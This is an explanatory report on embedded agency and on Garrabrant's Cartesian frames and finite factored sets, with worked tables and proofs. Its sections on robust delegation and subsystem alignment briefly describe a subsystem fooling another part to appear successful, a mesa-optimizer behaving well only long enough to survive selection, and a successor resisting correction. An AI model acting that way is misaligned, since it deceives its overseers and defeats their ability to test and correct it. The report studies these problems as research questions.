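# Which problems of embedded agency Cartesian frames and finite factored sets address

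## What is on the list of embedded agency problems?

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they act on. An agent here is anything that chooses among options in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a robot or a program. Most theories of rational choice place the agent outside its environment. The agent receives information and takes actions, but it is never among the things it has to reason about. An embedded agent is smaller than its world and made of the same material, and much of the standard theory doesn't work for it.

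Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew up the usual list of problems in an illustrated series of posts that began in October 2018 with *Embedded Agents*. The paper version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), surveys the obstacles informally and gives some partial solutions, without claiming a finished theory. Much of the material reorganises an older MIRI research agenda by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein.

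### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

Demski and Garrabrant explain embedded agency through two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold the whole game in his head. If he doesn't know which game he is playing, he can hold every candidate and discard the ones that don't match what he sees on the screen. Because he doesn't exist in the game, he never has to think about himself and can treat himself as an unchanging, indivisible atom.

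Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is a fact about that world, and only one of her possible actions happens. When she asks which of her options is best, she is comparing an event that will occur with others that won't, and it is unclear what that comparison means. Her head is smaller than the world, so she can't store one fully accurate hypothesis about it, let alone all of them. She therefore lacks the complete set of hypotheses that Bayesian reasoning starts with before ruling out those that conflict with the evidence. Emmy can also change herself, for better or worse, and her parts might come to pursue their own goals.

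Alexei has a mathematical counterpart in AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI is uncertain which computable environment it faces and picks the action with the highest expected reward. At step *k*, with the last step at *m*, it chooses

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

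The formula is easiest to read from the right. *U* is a universal computer and *q* is a program that might be running the environment. The last sum covers every program that, given the actions *a*₁ to *a*ₘ, would output exactly the observations *o* and rewards *r*. Each program has weight 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup>, where ℓ(*q*) is its length, so shorter programs count for more. The bracket adds up the future rewards. The alternating sums and maximums average over the environment's possible outputs and pick the best action in response at each later step. Under some assumptions, AIXI provably does reasonably well in every computable environment.

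AIXI's formula separates the agent from the world. The actions enter *U* as an input, and no program *q* has to model where they came from. Every *q* is computable but AIXI is not, so no *q* could contain the agent that evaluates the formula. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that AIXI has this problem, note that nothing in the environment can overwrite its policy, and also compare it to a person playing a video game. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that, as a result, if the environment contains a second AIXI, the true environment is no longer among the hypotheses that the first one considers. Several researchers have proposed variants of AIXI to fix this.

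Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI gets its rationality from being far bigger than the world it has to learn about. They accept that AIXI was never meant to be run, and say that their own answers needn't run either. But scaling AIXI down would produce an approximate Alexei, and Emmy has to solve problems that Alexei never meets in any form.

### Four complications, four problems

Emmy's position differs from Alexei's in four ways. An embedded agent

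- has no well-defined input and output channels;
- is smaller than its environment;
- can reason about itself and improve itself;
- consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

Demski and Garrabrant warn that these complications are "very entangled". For example, an agent can improve itself only because it has parts to rearrange. A world much larger than the agent can contain copies of it, and then it is no longer obvious where the agent's output is. Still, the four complications suggest dividing the subject into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

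The problem in decision theory is how an embedded agent can choose well. Ordinary optimisation takes a function from actions to scores and returns the action that scores highest. An embedded agent like Emmy has no such function, because she is part of the environment that the function would have to represent. The central open question, known as the problem of logical counterfactuals, is how an agent should reason about what would happen if it took action B when it can prove that it will take action A. The usual method, conditioning on the action, fails when the agent is certain that it won't take B, because B then has probability zero and its expected value is zero divided by zero. Proof-based agents can also fail. In the five-and-ten problem, Löb's theorem can lead such an agent to pick a $5 bill over a $10 one.

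Other agents add further problems. If the world contains copies of the agent or good predictors of it, as in Newcomb's problem, it is unclear how much the agent's choice controls. Extortion and coordination also raise open questions. The last item, logical updatelessness, starts from Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, in which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed to. Nobody knows how to make this work for an agent that is unsure what its own beliefs imply.

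The problem can look trivial from the outside, where anyone can see that the $10 bill is better. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes down a decision problem and asks which agent would do well in it has already solved most of the problem, by dividing the universe into a place for the agent and everything else.

Embedded world-models are models of the world that fit inside an agent much smaller than the world. Many guarantees for Bayesian learning assume realizability, meaning that the true environment has nonzero prior probability. Without realizability, an agent's beliefs can oscillate forever, and its estimates of averages or causes can go badly wrong. An embedded agent can't rely on realizability because a complete model of the world would include a complete model of the agent, which the agent is too small to contain.

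Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from one's own beliefs. For example, someone might know the exact laws of physics and still be unable to work out what they imply for tomorrow. Multi-level modelling is the problem of describing one world at several levels, such as atoms and tables, and moving between those descriptions. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent finds that its model or goal refers to things that don't exist. This is a real concern because nearly everything people value exists only in high-level descriptions. Naturalized induction is the task of learning a model of the world that includes the learner. Anthropic reasoning deals with how an observer should reason when several copies of that observer may exist.

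Robust delegation concerns an agent that hands its goals on to a more capable successor, which could be a new machine or the same agent after ten years of learning. Demski and Garrabrant argue that there is no deep difference between these cases for an embedded agent, since its future self is just another part of the environment. The original agent must judge the reliability of a successor it can't fully understand, and the successor must serve the goals of an agent that is confused and easily manipulated. Demski and Garrabrant compare the successor to an adult trying to help a toddler achieve the toddler's aims.

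Vingean reflection is the problem of trusting a smarter agent without being able to predict what it will do. People manage a mild version of this when they plan a driving route through a new city and leave the individual steps to their later selves. A formal agent that trusts its future self because it trusts the output of its own reasoning becomes inconsistent, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle. An agent that instead trusts its future self for no reason may put off a task forever because it can always do it later.

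Value learning is the successor's task of working out the original agent's goals, however inconsistent these are. Corrigibility is the problem of getting a successor to accept correction when its goals give it a reason to resist. Goodhart's law underlies both. It says that a measure tends to become a worse guide to the goal it stands for once someone optimises the measure. This can happen in four ways. The correlation between the measure and the goal may have been imperfect all along, as when a basketball team recruits on height alone. Extreme values may fall outside the range where the correlation held. Raising the measure may not bring about the goal, as with carrying an umbrella to make it rain. Or another agent may be gaming the measure.

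Subsystem alignment is the same problem among the parts of a single agent. An agent that wants to save the world may spend much of its time making money, and if it creates a subsystem that cares only about money, the two are now agents with different goals. Demski and Garrabrant want subgoals that refer to the main goal, so that the part of a house-building agent responsible for stairs cares about stairs only as parts of houses. They also want designs that don't depend on the parts being equally capable. If the part that acts becomes much more capable than the part that forms beliefs, it may find that the easiest way to appear successful is to fool the other part.

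The harder cases are unplanned. A search through a rich enough space of programs may find a program that is itself searching for something, called a mesa-optimizer. Its goal may match the outer goal only on the cases the search checked. The standard example is evolution, which selected for reproduction and produced people, who want many other things. A capable mesa-optimizer could behave well just long enough to survive the selection, and testing is a weak defence against this. Suppose a program must never print a 0 and nobody can read its code. The number of correct outputs an observer would need to see before being certain grows faster with the program's length than any computable function.

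The four problems overlap. Updateless decision theory needs an earlier self that could foresee every situation, which an agent smaller than its world can't do, so decision theory depends on embedded world-models. The umbrella-carrier's mistake is about counterfactuals, so robust delegation involves decision theory. Some proposals for delegation split a task among many copies of a weak agent, and each piece then needs subsystem alignment. A concept that helps with one problem may therefore help with several, and an answer to one may be simple only because it assumes another is solved.

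### Two formalisms and four grades of progress

Garrabrant later developed two formalisms with these problems in mind. The first, Cartesian frames, was introduced in October 2020. A frame consists of the agent's options, the environment's options, and a function that gives the possible world each pair produces. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) treats the boundary between agent and environment as one of many ways to divide up the world. Finite factored sets followed in 2021. A finite factored set consists of a finite set of possibilities and a set of questions about them, chosen so that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) uses this structure to define what it means for one thing to come before another.

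This report uses four grades to describe what a formalism contributes to a problem. A *definition* makes a concept precise, a *result* is a proved theorem, and a *proposal* is an idea sketched without proof. A problem is *untouched* if the formalism contributes nothing to it.

All four grades appear in Garrabrant's work. In the factored-sets paper he defines orthogonality, a structural counterpart of independence, and proves that its conditional form matches conditional independence in all probability distributions on the factored set. The applications to embedded agency come in a closing section that he calls "much more speculative" than the rest, and he warns that some of its ideas will very likely turn out to be dead ends. That section contains both an exact definition of what it means for an agent to observe an event and loose suggestions about causal loops. Garrabrant says that Cartesian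 frames describe what an agent could do and leave untouched the question of what it should do.

The best case for counting a definition as progress, even though it solves nothing, is in MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018). Soares and colleagues describe their aim there as "deconfusion", the ability to think about a topic without constantly lapsing into nonsense. One of their examples is infinity. The best mathematicians of 1700 had no coherent reply to someone who took "8 plus infinity is infinity" and subtracted infinity from both sides. A student today can answer using concepts that Georg Cantor and others worked out later. The other example is electromagnetism. Michael Faraday recorded what he understood about it in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell then compressed into three lines that anyone with the training could use.

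The problems on Demski and Garrabrant's list seem to need better concepts before they can be solved. For example, "What should Emmy choose?" has no answer until someone says what an option is for an agent that will take only one of them. *Embedded Curiosities*, the afterword to MIRI's original series, argues that current thinking about agency uses "the wrong basic concepts", because they don't carry over to the embedded case.

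But Cantor and Maxwell are the successes, and the exact definitions that led nowhere are forgotten. To be useful, a definition of "observe" or "option" has to give sensible results in cases people already understand, and then either help with a case they don't or make it possible to prove something that nobody could state before. Garrabrant holds his own work to a similar standard. In an interview with Filan (2021), *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he said the finished theory of Cartesian frames had left him unsatisfied. It starts from a function from the agent's and the environment's choices to the world, and he had come to think that this function needed explaining in terms of something more basic.

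## What does a Cartesian frame define?

That function, together with the two sets of choices it combines, is all there is to a Cartesian frame. Let *W* be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over *W* is a triple

$$C = (A, E, \cdot) \quad \text{with} \quad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

where *A* is a set of options for the agent and *E* is a set of options for the environment. If the agent takes option *a* and the environment takes option *e*, the result is the world *a* · *e*. A frame with finitely many options is just a table. It has a row for each of the agent's options, a column for each of the environment's, and a possible world in every cell.

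Game theorists describe games with the same kind of table, but they put payoffs in the cells. "Option" is also broader here than "move". An option for the environment is one way that everything outside the agent, including other agents, could be, so nobody has to choose it. An option for the agent is a way the agent could choose to be, such as performing a single act or following a policy for a whole year.

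*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* notes two origins for the name. One is the Cartesian soul, which is separate from the physical world, as AIXI is from its environment. The other is the Cartesian product *A* × *E*, the set of all pairs of an element of *A* and an element of *E*.

### An umbrella, the weather and a meteor

The running example in Garrabrant's slides *Cartesian Frames* (2020) is an agent that decides whether to carry an umbrella, in weather that may be rainy or sunny. In the first version, the agent chooses without seeing the weather. There are four possible worlds, labeled by initials, such as *ur* for "umbrella, rain" and *ns* for "no umbrella, sun".

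| | rain | sun |
|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* |

A property is a set of worlds. "The agent has an umbrella" is {*ur*, *us*}, and "it is raining" is {*ur*, *nr*}. The agent can *ensure* a property if some row lies entirely inside it, and *prevent* it if some row lies entirely outside it. If the agent can do both, the property is *controllable*. Having an umbrella is controllable because the top row lies inside {*ur*, *us*} and the bottom row lies outside it. Rain isn't controllable, because each row contains one rainy world and one sunny one.

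A property *P* is *observable* if, for any two options *a* and *b*, the agent also has an option that amounts to "*a* if *P*, otherwise *b*". This agent can't observe rain, because the table has no row reading *ur*, *ns*, which would be the option "umbrella if it rains, otherwise none".

In the second version, the agent looks outside before choosing, so it has two more options: carrying the umbrella only in rain, or only in sun. The third version adds a column in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every entry in that column is *m*, since there is no agent to carry anything.

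| | rain | sun | meteor |
|---|---|---|---|
| umbrella | *ur* | *us* | *m* |
| no umbrella | *nr* | *ns* | *m* |
| umbrella only in rain | *ur* | *ns* | *m* |
| umbrella only in sun | *nr* | *us* | *m* |

Without its last column, this table is the frame for the second version. The next table gives the results for all three. It omits the property that holds in every world and the one that holds in none, both of which are always observable.

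| Version | Controllable | Observable |
|---|---|---|
| weather unseen | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*} | nothing else |
| weather seen | {*ur*, *us*}, {*nr*, *ns*}, {*ur*, *ns*}, {*nr*, *us*} | {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*} |
| weather seen, meteor possible | nothing | {*ur*, *nr*}, {*us*, *ns*}, {*m*} and their unions |

Seeing the weather also increases what the agent controls. It can now guarantee that its umbrella matches the weather, {*ur*, *ns*}, or that it doesn't, {*nr*, *us*}. A frame gives no row priority over another. We could treat "umbrella" and "no umbrella" as the basic options and build the other two as policies from them, or we could start from "match the weather" and "defy the weather" and build "always carry an umbrella" as "match in rain, defy in sun".

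Because the meteor might strike, the agent can't control any property. To control a property, the agent needs one row whose worlds all have it and another whose worlds all lack it. Those two rows can't share a world, but here every row contains *m*. The agent can still ensure some things, such as "if no meteor strikes, I have an umbrella", which is {*ur*, *us*, *m*}. It can also observe whether the meteor strikes, even though it doesn't exist in the world where the meteor strikes. Every row has *m* in the meteor column, so option *b* already counts as "*a* if the meteor strikes, otherwise *b*".

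The first two versions give the results most people would expect. The third is more awkward, because no real agent can rule out every disaster, and a single column like this one leaves an agent controlling nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* offers two ways around this. One is to treat what the agent can ensure, instead of what it can control, as its outputs. The other is to assume there is no meteor, which deletes the column and brings back the second version.

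### The formal definitions

For a frame *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·), the properties that the agent can ensure, prevent and control are

$$\mathrm{Ensure}(C) = \{P \subseteq W : \exists a \in A \;\, \forall e \in E, \; a \cdot e \in P\}$$

$$\mathrm{Prevent}(C) = \{P \subseteq W : \exists a \in A \;\, \forall e \in E, \; a \cdot e \notin P\}$$

$$\mathrm{Ctrl}(C) = \mathrm{Ensure}(C) \cap \mathrm{Prevent}(C)$$

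The definition of observables needs a preliminary step. Given a property *P* and two options *a*₀ and *a*₁, let if(*P*, *a*₀, *a*₁) be the set of options that carry out the policy "*a*₀ if *P*, otherwise *a*₁". An option *a* belongs to this set when, for every *e* in *E*,

- if *a* · *e* is in *P*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₀ · *e*;
- if *a* · *e* is not in *P*, then *a* · *e* = *a*₁ · *e*.

The observable properties are those for which such an option always exists:

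$$\mathrm{Obs}(C) = \{P \subseteq W : \forall a_0, a_1 \in A \;\, \exists a \in A, \; a \in \mathrm{if}(P, a_0, a_1)\}$$

The test in the two bullet points applies to the world that *a* itself brings about. If the agent's choice affects *P*, the agent is trying to condition its choice on a result of that choice.

An agent that can ensure a property can also ensure any weaker one. An agent that can observe both *P* and *Q* can also observe "*P* or *Q*". It has an option *a*₂ that does *a*₀ if *P* holds and *a*₁ otherwise, so it also has an option that does *a*₀ if *Q* holds and *a*₂ otherwise. This second option does *a*₀ whenever *P* or *Q* holds, and *a*₁ when neither does. An agent that can observe *P* can also observe "not *P*", by swapping *a*₀ and *a*₁.

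In a Cartesian frame, whatever follows logically from an agent's observations is also observable. Unlike most models of agents, a frame doesn't distinguish between what the agent senses and what it infers. This makes the theory simpler, but a frame therefore can't represent logical uncertainty, in which an agent has evidence and hasn't yet worked out what it implies.

"Observable" means something very different from "known", as two extreme frames over the same four umbrella worlds show. In the first, the agent is a powerless bystander with one option, and the environment has four, one for each world. The bystander controls nothing but observes every property *P*, because with only one option *a*, the policy "*a* if *P*, otherwise *a*" is always available. In the second frame, the umbrella-carrier and the weather together form one agent with four options, and the environment has only one.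 This agent controls every property except the two trivial ones, which are the only properties it observes.

One might object that the bystander is blind and the all-powerful agent sees everything. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* replies that the theory is about choices, and that the nearest thing to an input in such a theory is whatever an agent can condition its choices on. This answer is consistent, but it implies that anything with only one option, such as a rock, "observes" the whole world, so the definition is informative only for agents that have real alternatives.

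Giving an agent more options never reduces what it controls, but can increase or reduce what it observes. The umbrella-carrier gained observables when it gained the two weather-dependent options. The bystander would lose most of its observables if it gained a second option that led to different worlds.

### Nothing is both observable and controllable

The two extreme frames illustrate a general theorem. If *E* is non-empty, then Ctrl(*C*) ∩ Obs(*C*) = ∅, so an agent can't observe anything it controls. The proof uses a lemma about columns.

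**Lemma.** If *P* is observable, every column of the table lies either entirely inside *P* or entirely outside it.

Suppose instead that some column *e* is mixed. Then *a*₀ · *e* is outside *P* for some option *a*₀, and *a*₁ · *e* is inside *P* for some option *a*₁. Because *P* is observable, the agent also has an option *a* that does *a*₀ if *P* and *a*₁ otherwise. If *a* · *e* is inside *P*, then it equals *a*₀ · *e*, which is outside *P*. If *a* · *e* is outside *P*, then it equals *a*₁ · *e*, which is inside *P*. Both cases are contradictory, so no column can be mixed.

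**Theorem.** If *E* is non-empty, no property is both controllable and observable.

Suppose *P* is controllable. Then some option *a*₁ ensures *P* and some option *a*₀ prevents it. Take any *e* in *E*. The world *a*₁ · *e* is in *P* and *a*₀ · *e* is not, so column *e* is mixed. By the lemma, *P* isn't observable.

The contradiction in the lemma comes from a policy of making *P* false if it is true and true if it is false. Rohin Shah, who summarised the theory in his Alignment Newsletter, compares this to the sentence "this sentence is false". He restates the lemma as the claim that an observable property must be completely under the environment's control.

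The theorem needs *E* to be non-empty because a statement about every *e* in an empty set is automatically true. An agent with options but no possible environments would therefore both control and observe every property.

The lemma gives a necessary but not sufficient condition for observability. In the first umbrella frame, one column is entirely rainy and the other entirely sunny, yet the agent can't observe rain because it lacks the conditional options. The agent can't control rain either, so a property can be neither observable nor controllable.

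If an agent can both observe and ensure a property *P*, then *P* holds in every world in the table, whichever option the agent chooses. Some option ensures *P*, so every column contains at least one world in *P*. By the lemma, every column then lies entirely inside *P*.

Someone can control whether a lamp is on and also see that it is on without contradicting the theorem, because a frame bundles all of an agent's choices into a single option. If each row covers a year of choices, the agent observes only what it can condition on from the start of the year, which excludes the state of a lamp it has yet to switch on. An agent that learns over time needs a series of frames, and Garrabrant later builds one. He takes the theorem as a first hint of time, because whatever an agent observes must in some sense come before whatever it controls.

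### Comparing one frame with another

A *morphism* is a way of using the agent of one frame in the environment of another. From *C* = (*A*, *E*, ·) to *D* = (*B*, *F*, ⋆), it consists of two functions, *g* from *A* to *B* and *h* from *F* to *E*, such that

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f \quad \text{for all } a \in A,\ f \in F$$

The function *g* translates each option of *C*'s agent into an option of *D*'s agent, and *h* translates each environment of *D* into an environment of *C*. The equation requires that pairing an option of *C*'s agent with a translated environment give the same world as pairing the translated option with the original environment.

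*Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a version of the theory written for philosophers, gives the example of a driver who can take a seaside road or a highway. Each cell of the table records how much she likes that outcome. The seaside road is worth 1 in rain, 5 under cloud and 7 in sun, and the highway is always worth 5. Then she discovers a country road that is worth 6 in any weather. There is a morphism from the old frame to the new one that matches each original road and each kind of weather with itself.

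If there is a morphism (*g*, *h*) from *C* to *D*, then *D*'s agent can ensure everything that *C*'s agent can, and in this sense is at least as strong. Suppose option *a* ensures *P* in *C*. For any state *f* of *D*'s environment, *g*(*a*) ⋆ *f* equals *a* · *h*(*f*), which is in *P*, so *g*(*a*) ensures *P* in *D*. The same argument shows that *D*'s agent can prevent everything that *C*'s agent can, and therefore control everything that *C*'s agent can.

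Some differences between frames also don't matter. Suppose the umbrella-carrier can hold its umbrella in either hand, and the worlds don't specify which. The table then has two identical rows. Deleting duplicate rows and columns gives the *biextensional collapse* of a frame, and two frames are *biextensionally equivalent* if their collapses are the same apart from the labels on rows and columns. Equivalent frames have the same controllables and the same observables. Two options therefore count as separate only if they lead to different worlds in at least one column, and the theory needs no account of what goes on inside the agent.

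A Cartesian frame is exactly a Chu space, an existing mathematical structure that generalises matrices and several kinds of algebra. The operations that combine frames closely match those of linear logic. Garrabrant introduced the new name because he interprets the rows as an agent's options and so asks different questions about the same mathematics.

One operation is the sum of two frames, in which the agent first picks one of the frames and then an option within it. Garrabrant (2020) originally claimed in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited* that an agent controls a property in the sum exactly when it controls that property in one of the two frames. Ramana Kumar posted a counterexample with two small frames over the worlds *x* and *y*.

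| First frame | *e*₁ | *e*₂ | | Second frame | *f*₁ | *f*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*₁ | *y* | *x* | | *b*₁ | *x* | *y* |
| *a*₂ | *x* | *x* | | *b*₂ | *y* | *y* |

The agent can guarantee *x* but not rule it out in the first frame, and can rule it out but not guarantee it in the second, so it controls nothing in either. An agent that can choose between the two frames can either guarantee *x* or rule it out, so it controls *x*. Garrabrant deleted the claim and attributed the mistake to the danger of proofs that look trivial. The early theory dealt only with what an agent can ensure, and the corresponding claim about ensuring is true except in a degenerate case. The mistake doesn't seem to have affected anything else.

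Kumar also formalised Cartesian frames in HOL, a system of higher-order logic in which a computer checks each step of a proof. He mentioned this in the written chat that accompanied Garrabrant's 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets*. This checking is good protection against slips in "trivial" proofs, but it can't establish whether "observable" is a good definition of observing.

### Where the boundary goes

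The first complication on Demski and Garrabrant's list was that an embedded agent has no well-defined input and output channels. A frame separates agent from environment, as AIXI's formula does, but the underlying set *W* doesn't, so a theorist can define many frames over the same worlds. The umbrella-carrier, the bystander and the all-powerful agent are three frames over the same four worlds, and none of them is the true one. In Shah's example of a sports team, one frame treats the team as the agent and the opponents as part of the environment, while another treats a single player as the agent and includes the teammates in the environment too.

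Inputs and outputs are then derived from the table. For example, someone who gives an order moves their mouth and also utters words, and it is unclear which of these is the output. A frame doesn't require choosing one, since the speaker may be able to ensure both, along with everything that follows from them. The theory also starts without a list of variables such as "weather" or "speech". Judea Pearl's work on causality derives causal diagrams from probabilities over variables that someone has already chosen. Garrabrant wanted to derive control, observation, subagents and time in a similar spirit, but from only options and worlds.

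In the terms used here, this is a definition together with some results, and it improves on fixed channels. Garrabrant also expected derived notions of input and output to be easier to approximate, and so less sensitive to exactly where someone draws the boundary. The definition of observability is not enough to achieve this by itself. Shah points out that it is all or nothing, since a single missing conditional policy makes a property unobservable.

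The second umbrella frame shows how strict this requirement is. Suppose the agent lacks only the option of carrying an umbrella just when it's sunny. It can still choose to carry one just when it rains, so its behaviour can depend on the weather. But by the definition it can't observe rain at all, because it lacks the policy "no umbrella if it rains, otherwise umbrella". Most real agents lack some policies of this sort. A useful notion of partial observation would have to count the available conditional policies or weigh how much they matter, which the basic definition doesn't do.

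### What a frame takes for granted

A frame assumes that the agent can choose any row, and the table already contains the world that each row would produce. Philosophers often think about decisions this way. Garrabrant and colleagues cite Richard Jeffrey, who defined an act as a proposition that the agent can make true if he pleases. Emmy, however, will take only one of her options and can't say what the others would have led to. A frame for Emmy would already contain those answers, but the theory doesn't explain where they come from.

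For the same reason, Shah notes, frames don't apply directly to deterministic physical laws, under which only one thing can happen. If someone has already decided to model part of the world as making choices, a frame is suitable for describing that part's point of view.

Frames also contain no beliefs, no utilities and no account of what the agent will actually do. Newcomb's problem shows what this leaves out. An agent may take one closed box, or that box plus an open one holding a small sum. A predictor has put a large sum in the closed box if it expected the agent to leave the open one. Garrabrant and colleagues use the usual table, with two rows for the agent's options and two columns for whether the closed box contains money. The table doesn't record that the predictor is usually right, and the puzzle depends on that fact. The paper leaves probabilities over environments for future work,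 and without those probabilities the claim that an agent maximises expected utility can't be stated within the theory. Garrabrant and colleagues expect utilities to be easier to add, and the driver's table already comes close, since its cells hold her preferences.

The theory also does not identify agents. Shah warns readers not to expect a result that shows how to find agents inside a neural network. To illustrate, he writes a frame for the atmosphere, whose "options" are to trap sunlight or not, in an environment where the ice sheets may or may not melt. The world is hot if both happen, cool if neither does, and neutral otherwise. The definitions still apply. The atmosphere can ensure that the world is at least neutral, and it can prevent the world from being hot, but it controls nothing, because either option can lead to the neutral world. Shah chose the example because nobody should model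 the atmosphere as an agent. One can write a frame for almost anything, so having one is no evidence that a system makes choices.

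## What does a finite factored set define?

A Cartesian frame assumes the product *A* × *E*, which lets a theorist change the agent's option while holding the environment's fixed. In the interview with Filan, Garrabrant said he wanted to derive this product instead, by working out what makes a set of possibilities a product. That attempt led to finite factored sets. The theory begins with a single set of possibilities, with no agent in it, and a product is one of several structures the set can have.

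### Partitions and factorizations

A *partition* of a set *S* divides it into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover all of *S*. We can read a partition as a question about the elements of *S*, with one part for each answer. Take the four strings of two bits, *S* = {00, 01, 10, 11}, and three questions about them:

- *First* (what is the first bit?) is {{00, 01}, {10, 11}};
- *Second* (what is the second bit?) is {{00, 10}, {01, 11}};
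- *Match* (do the bits match?) is {{00, 11}, {01, 10}}.

A *factorization* of *S* is a set *B* of partitions, called factors, such that each way of choosing one part from every factor picks out exactly one element of *S*. Each factor must have more than one part. {*First*, *Second*} is a factorization, because the answers "0" and "1" pick out 01 and the other three combinations work the same way. {*First*, *Match*} is one too. For example, if the first bit is 0 and the bits don't match, the string must be 01. But {*First*, *Second*, *Match*} isn't a factorization, because no string has 0 for both bits and bits that don't match. *First* alone isn't one either, because the answer "0" leaves two strings.

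A finite factored set is a pair (*S*, *B*), where *S* is finite and *B* is a factorization of it. The size of *S* is the product of the numbers of parts in the factors, so a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, whose single factor is the question "which element is it?". Our four strings have four factorizations, the single-factor one and the three pairs from *First*, *Second* and *Match*. The number of factorizations grows quickly but unevenly with the size of the set. Garrabrant counts 61 for six elements, 1,681 for eight and more than 13 million for twelve.

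### History, orthogonality and time

The *history* of a question *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors whose answers settle the answer to *X*. Write *s* ~<sub>*X*</sub> *t* when *s* and *t* give the same answer to *X*. Then *h*(*X*) is the smallest *H* ⊆ *B* such that

$$\text{for all } s, t \in S: \quad \text{if } s \sim_b t \text{ for every } b \in H, \text{ then } s \sim_X t$$

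A smallest set exists because whenever two sets of factors *C* and *D* each settle *X*, the factors they share also settle *X*. To see this, suppose that *s* and *t* agree on every shared factor. Let *r* be a hybrid that matches *s* on the factors in *C* and *t* on all the others. Such an element exists because every combination of answers corresponds to exactly one element. Since *r* agrees with *s* on all of *C*, it gives the same answer to *X* as *s*. It also agrees with *t* on all of *D*, because *s* and *t* agree on the shared factors, so it gives the same answer to *X* as *t*. Therefore *s* and *t* agree on *X*. Garrabrant calls the function that builds these hybrids the chimera function.

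Two further definitions use histories:

- *X* and *Y* are *orthogonal*, written *X* ⊥ *Y*, if their histories share no factor;
- *X* is *before* *Y* if *h*(*X*) ⊆ *h*(*Y*), and strictly before *Y* if *h*(*Y*) also contains something more.

The next table works these out for all four factorizations of the two-bit strings.

| Factors | History of *First* | History of *Second* | History of *Match* | Orthogonal pair |
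|---|---|---|---|---|
| *First*, *Second* | *First* | *Second* | *First*, *Second* | *First* and *Second* |
| *First*, *Match* | *First* | *First*, *Match* | *Match* | *First* and *Match* |
| *Second*, *Match* | *Second*, *Match* | *Second* | *Match* | *Second* and *Match* |
| "Which string?" | "Which string?" | "Which string?" | "Which string?" | none |

If the factors are *First* and *Second*, both come strictly before *Match*, as when someone tosses two coins separately and then compares them. If the factors are *First* and *Match*, both come strictly before *Second*, as when someone tosses one coin for the first bit and another to decide whether the second bit will copy it. The four possible strings are the same in each case, so the order comes from the choice of factors.

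Two questions can fail to be orthogonal even when every combination of their answers is possible. A two-bit string can start with 0 or 1, and its bits can match or differ, in all four combinations. But if *First* and *Second* are the factors, changing only the first bit always changes whether the bits match, so *First* and *Match* are not orthogonal.

"Before" can also be defined from orthogonality alone, because *X* is before *Y* exactly when every question orthogonal to *Y* is also orthogonal to *X*. If *h*(*X*) is a subset of *h*(*Y*), any question whose history is disjoint from *h*(*Y*) also has a history disjoint from *h*(*X*). If it isn't, some factor is in *h*(*X*) but not in *h*(*Y*), and that factor is orthogonal to *Y* but not to *X*.

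Whether this order deserves the name "time" is a separate question. In the talk *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant tries the definition on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. The factors are the cells' starting states. The history of a cell's state after one step consists of the starting states in a 3 × 3 square around it, and after two steps the square is 5 × 5. One cell's state comes before another's when its square lies inside the other's, and two states are orthogonal when their squares don't overlap. The squares resemble the past light cones of relativity, which contain everything that could have influenced an event.

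This is the right answer, but it depends on choosing the starting cells as factors, and that choice already puts the start first. In the discussion under *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant agreed that a large Game of Life computation has an enormous number of other factorizations, which give different meanings to "before".

A commenter there, cousin_it, made the sharper objection that being "before" in this sense looks less like causation than like depending on fewer basic facts. In cousin_it's example, Bob looks inside ten envelopes and tells Alice what was in three of them. Alice's knowledge depends on those three envelopes and Bob's depends on all ten, so Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's, even though she got it from him. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed that "causal" wasn't quite the right word, but pointed out that the contents of three envelopes do seem to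 come before the contents of all ten. Garrabrant said this was partly why he talks about time and not causality. In his view, Alice's knowledge is nothing more than its information content, so how she got it makes no difference.

When cousin_it asked what a scientist could conclude from learning that *X* is before *Y*, Garrabrant began, "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He then offered several partial answers, including that anything useless for learning about *Y* is also useless for learning about *X*. This one follows from the definitions. I'd read "before" as "depends on no more than", and check in each application whether it matches clock time.

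### Learning that the bits match

Learning something can connect questions that were separate. Suppose that *First* and *Second* are the factors, and we learn that the bits match. The first bit now tells us the second. To capture this, Garrabrant defines the history of *X* given an event *E*, written *h*(*X* | *E*). An event is any subset of *S*, here {00, 11}. The conditional history is the smallest set of factors *H* that meets two conditions:

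- among the elements of *E*, the answers to the factors in *H* settle the answer to *X*;
- for any *s* and *t* in *E*, the hybrid that takes its answers to the factors in *H* from *s* and its other answers from *t* is also in *E*.

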